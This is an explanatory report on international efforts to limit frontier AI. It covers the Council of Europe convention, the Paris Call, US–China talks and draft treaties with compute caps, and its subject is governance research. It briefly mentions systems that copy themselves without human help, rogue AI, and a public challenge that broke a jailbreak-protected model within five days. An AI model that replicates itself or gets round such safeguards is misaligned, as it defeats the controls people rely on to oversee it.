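The Council of Europe, an organization of 46 states separate from the European Union, adopted a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. By February 2025 the convention had thirteen signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). As of August 2026 it was the only binding international treaty on AI, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

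The treaty binds only those that ratify it. The Ukrainian legal site Sud.ua reported that the European Parliament backed the EU's membership by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, leaving the final decision to the EU's Council. North Macedonia signed more recently and had yet to study what ratification would require.

The convention aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the Greek outlet Newsbeast, states must take measures that match the severity and likelihood of the risks. This leaves each government to judge both, a flexibility that North Macedonia's justice minister, Igor Filkov, praised, according to Meta.mk. The convention does not require states to apply it to national security work, and it provides for meetings of the parties but no court. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* found that it creates no duty specific to general-purpose AI, so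 a state could ratify it and still train a model of any size.

On 9 November 2026 the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with the heads of ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports that the signers promise a common framework for assessing risks and a system of early warnings, and plan a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format. Nothing in the Paris Call is legally binding. The legal scholar Florian Martin-Bariteau told Global News that voluntary promises without regulators to follow them up had not worked before.

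One advantage of the Paris Call over a treaty is that some of the companies that build frontier models have signed it. But Google, Meta, the United States and China have not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

Twenty states moved slightly closer to the researchers' proposals at the UN in September 2026. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that their joint statement asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Canada, Germany and South Africa signed it, as did Türkiye, which opposes a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. The institution would have no power to forbid anything, and the signers have agreed only to explore it. On the same day, President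 Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

Trump has nevertheless agreed to talk with China. In May 2026 the two governments decided to start a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a first round in September. Days later Trump and Xi Jinping announced a channel for handling AI incidents. The Greek outlet InfoCom noted that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not define which incidents count or what each side must tell the other.

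After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both accounts, neither of which quotes an agreed text. Trump was still rejecting global regulation of AI that day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

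| Text | Status, December 2026 | Binding force | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Researchers' draft | High | High on compute and chips, low on research | High for most parties, low for the United States and China |
| Miotti and Wasil | Researchers' draft | High | High on the compute cap | Low until parties create an agency |
| Finke | Researcher's outline | High, with a quick exit | Moderate | Moderate: a new body sets the conditions for lifting limits |
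| Council of Europe convention | Treaty that states are still joining | High after ratification | Low | Low: meetings of the parties |
| Paris Call | Signed by six states and ten companies | Very low | Low | Very low |
| US–China statements | Announced by the two governments | Very low | Very low | None |

The gap between the first three rows and the last three is very wide, and Scher and colleagues do not expect states to cross it at once. Their staged plan starts with declarations and moves on to secure channels between American and Chinese officials, which the new incident channel resembles. In the same stage as those channels, the two countries would notify each other before large training runs and exchange confidential lists of their most dangerous systems. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, in September Trump said of sharing with China, "I'm not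 looking to open it up," because the United States was ahead by at least a year.

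## Can limits on frontier AI be written so that they do not go out of date?

A fixed cap on training compute weakens every year because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Negotiators could instead forbid models that fail a test for dangerous abilities, or forbid all work that meets a general standard, such as "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) in the draft by Scher and colleagues. More efficient training does not loosen either of these limits, but each depends much more on who applies it than a compute cap does.

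### How fast a compute cap loosens

A compute cap leaves little to interpret, because an inspector with the training records could add up the operations. The Scher draft specifies how to count them, so that a developer cannot lower the total by switching to a less precise number format.

A fixed cap on training compute allows more capable systems as training methods improve. If methods become g times more efficient each year, reaching a given capability takes 1/g as much compute as it did the year before. After t years, a cap of C allows a capability that would have needed C × gᵗ at the start. To hold the permitted capability steady, the parties would have to lower the cap to C ÷ gᵗ.

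The draft sets the cap, C, at 10²⁴ FLOP. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four earlier estimates of g into the newest one, about 2.5, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. At 2.5, the cap would after five years allow models that would take about 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. That is roughly the current frontier, since the largest training runs had probably just passed that level, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). To keep such models prohibited, the parties would by then have to cut the cap to 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft starts to require inspectors' approval.

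Other estimates are much higher. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, gives an estimate of about 60.

| g | Basis | What a 10²⁴ cap allows after three years, in today's FLOP | Cap needed after three years | Years until the cap must fall to 10²² |
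|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Low end of Tadepalli's range | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²³ | 11 |
| 2.5 | Tadepalli's main estimate | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²² | 5 |
| 3 | Trend that Scher and colleagues cite | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 10²⁷ | 10²¹ | 2 |
| 60 | MIRI's high estimate | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1 |

The newest estimate may not be the best one for setting a training cap. Tadepalli relies mainly on how fast the compute needed to run a model has fallen, whereas a cap depends on the compute needed to train one. Epoch AI's figure covers all training, but developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and some of the trend lines are based on a handful of models.

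Errors in g also compound. If the parties agreed to lower the cap by a factor of 2.5 each year and the true figure was 10, the cap would be 64 times too loose after three years. If the true figure was 1.5, it would be nearly five times too strict.

An agreement might slow algorithmic progress and so lower g. The Scher draft restricts research into more efficient training, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that better methods help small training runs much less than large ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of progress may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20, or about 1.35 a year. But as Epoch AI points out, the experiments behind this finding used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying it to a cap a million times higher is partly guesswork. The same study attributes 72 percent of the measured progress (on a logarithmic scale) to a single design change, the move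 to the transformer, and if progress comes in jumps like this, no smooth schedule will match it.

The parties also cannot lower the cap forever. With a cap of 10²¹ FLOP, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored could reach the limit in about 18 hours, so inspectors would have to find and watch ever smaller groups of chips. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that compute limits would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

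### What the cap does not count

A developer can also get a stronger model while staying under the cap, for example by doing more post-training, the further training of an existing model. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because the company had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. The Scher draft sets a separate, lower cap on post-training but does not specify whether successive runs on one model count together. Twenty runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP would each fall below the reporting line, though together they would exceed the post-training cap.

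Models can also improve after training by using more computation on each answer, for example by reasoning for longer. The draft counts only computation that changes the model, so it leaves this out. Barnett sees a partial safeguard, because if dangerous results take a great deal of such computation, only large clusters can produce them, and inspectors would already be monitoring those. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think it obvious that existing models could do much toward building superintelligence just by running. That judgment is already out of date, since AI companies now report that their models speed up the companies' research.

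A third gap is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. At that ratio, a model trained just under the draft's reporting line could nearly match one trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Modern models may not compress so well. A distilled model does not normally surpass the original, so distillation does more to widen access to frontier capabilities than to advance them. Developers could distill any of the older models that the draft leaves in use.

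### Testing for dangerous abilities

A ban on dangerous abilities might never need relaxing, because it would target the danger itself rather than using compute as a stand-in for risk. Finke's examples are systems that can copy themselves without human help, carry out cyberattacks at a certain level, or do a large share of today's intellectual work. But Finke adds that nobody has yet specified levels of ability that hold up against attempts to get round them.

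Timing is a bigger problem, because the test comes after at least some of the training. If the model fails, the developer can promise to delete it, but Barnett argues that other governments could not verify the deletion. The files of the best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A model that needs 10,000 or more chips to train may need only a few to run. The agency in the Scher draft could catch some models that would fail earlier, because it may ask for copies during training.

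Test results also depend on how hard the testers try. Scher and colleagues note that a new way of prompting could make an old model do much better on a critical test. The model might then be within a limit one year and over it the next, although nobody had altered it.

Companies already face these disputes. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the section on this risk did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought a staff survey in the report offered little evidence, partly because of its sample size and question framing. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the assessment also relied substantially on non-public evidence. If a treaty drew its line at the ability to automate AI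 research, a government could defend its own companies with a similar assessment, and a rival could hardly contest it without seeing the internal evidence.

Tests would be more useful for correcting a compute cap than for replacing it. The Scher draft lets its agency test permitted models and use the results to decide whether to change the limits. The agency would also know how much compute each model had used, so it could estimate g directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the growth of efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns in its field, because the companies do not publish the data.

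### A standard that covers any method

The phrase "materially advance toward ASI" does not mention any technique, so a developer cannot escape it by inventing a new one, but can get round it by taking small steps. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed for training by 20 percent. At a g of 2.5, that is about three months of ordinary progress, and few people would say that it "dramatically" reduces the compute, which is the draft's test for restricted research. But ten such improvements would cut the compute by almost 90 percent. The draft does not specify whether to judge each step or the total.

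Someone therefore has to make rulings, and under the draft it would be the agency's research division, to which every party sends a representative. The division would sort restricted research into work that states must monitor and work that they must forbid, and answer questions from researchers. Scher and colleagues compare it to the American officials who decide from day to day which nuclear information is secret. Over time its rulings could turn a loose phrase into detailed rules, as the rulings of European judges and officials did with the competition articles of the Treaty of Rome. But if the United States or China vetoed them, each government would go back to judging its own laboratories.

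### Who could change the numbers

Any procedure for changing a cap has to keep up with g. Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol take at least a year to go from proposal to taking effect. In a year, a compute cap would loosen by a factor of 2.5 on Tadepalli's estimate, or 10 on Epoch AI's. States needed twenty months to add Novichoks to the chemical weapons schedules, and in that time the cap would loosen by a factor of nearly 5 on the first estimate, or 46 on the second. A yearly vote might therefore keep up if g is near the low estimates, but probably not if it is 10.

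The Scher draft's emergency changes are faster, but after thirty days the old limit returns unless both the United States and China approve the new one. Scher and colleagues say that requiring consensus protects against short-term pressure to relax the limits. It does protect against a vote to raise the cap, but a fixed cap becomes less restrictive over time, so a deadlock favours whichever government wants looser limits.

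Negotiators could reverse this by having the treaty lower the cap by a set factor each year unless the parties agree to hold it. A deadlock would then tighten the limits. The factor would certainly be wrong, but a cap that falls too fast is easier to correct than one that falls too slowly. If it falls too fast, it will block harmless models, and their developers will complain loudly enough for governments to notice. If it falls too slowly, nobody may notice until someone has trained a dangerous model, which Barnett rates as almost impossible to reverse.

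### Finke's conditions for relaxing the limits

Finke asks how parties should decide to raise a cap or end an agreement, and judges the options by four criteria. The most important is accuracy, meaning that the condition for a change should be met only when the risks have fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it without reducing them. Sovereignty, which includes having a way out of the agreement, is second. Finke gives less weight to verifiability, meaning that everyone can tell whether the condition has been met, and to precedent in earlier treaties.

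No option does well on all four. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has good precedents, such as the American-Soviet strategic arms treaty of 1991, which ran for fifteen years with possible five-year extensions. But the limits would expire whether or not AI had become safer, and developers could spend the last months preparing to race. Lifting the limits after a period without AI accidents would be easy to sabotage, because anyone who wants to keep them could cause an accident.

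Progress in safety research would be the most accurate condition, but it is hard to measure. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none got it to fail on all ten test questions. Its developers then opened the challenge to the public, and several people did so within five days.

That is why Finke would give a new organization five years to propose the conditions. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society, and the parties would have to accept them. If the parties could not agree within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it.

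The idea comes from the 1985 ozone convention, which committed states to research before they knew what limits to set. Finke's version puts the limits in force from the start, because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer. But a government that wanted to escape the limits could reject every proposal until they expired. Finke suggests that a chosen group of parties could decide instead, though any government outside the group would give up some control over when its obligations end.

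Finke accepts that a cap on compute does not stop progress. At a g of 2.5, a fixed cap would also become a hundred times looser in the five years before the conditions took effect. Parties may stop trusting each other sooner than that. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower whose stocks of chips keep growing. More chips let a country that secretly breaks the pause catch up sooner, which leaves the other less time to respond. In Gan's example, catching up takes twelve months at the start and less than six after two years. After about nineteen months, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth to at least one side. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months.

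Gan chose these numbers for illustration. The model assumes that compute doubles every six months, slightly faster than the seven months Cunningham and colleagues report, so the real limit might come somewhat later. The Scher draft could slow the process more directly, because it lets the American-Chinese council cap yearly production of AI chips.

### Why four months' notice

Finke's four-month notice period is as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that was far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit, and starts to build. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale centre will take twelve months, which would give the parties more time. Four months is fairly short for a treaty. About 28 percent of the 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites had notice periods of four months or less.

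The reasoning fits a cap near today's frontier, as Finke assumes. Under the Scher cap, an outsider would not need a giant data centre, because about 96 H100 chips, which cost around $3 million in 2025, could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in four months. But its model would still be well behind the best ones that the parties trained before the agreement, so it would be a poor reason to leave the agreement. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier.

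### A body that loosens or a limit that nobody can change

An agency with power over the limits would be an obvious target for lobbying. Finke expects companies to work hard to meet any condition for relaxing the limits, whatever its purpose, and others to try to keep the limits after they stop being useful. Governments could also pressure the head of the agency in the Scher draft, because the council of the United States and China appoints that person for four years and can recall them at any time.

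Under most treaties, a rule that nobody can change is at least stable, but a fixed compute cap goes out of date. Paralysis is therefore a greater risk here than a weak agency. Negotiators can reduce both risks by making limits easier to lower than to raise. The agency could lower a limit by itself, and the lower limit would stand until the parties voted to reverse it. Raising a limit would require the parties' consent and published test results. A captured agency could then do little harm by loosening limits, but it could still fail to tighten them, so the cap should also fall automatically.

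Governments would be tempted to leave such a system if they thought it had become too strict. The parties could reduce this risk by letting the agency exempt particular uses, as the Scher draft does for medical technology, without raising the cap for everyone.
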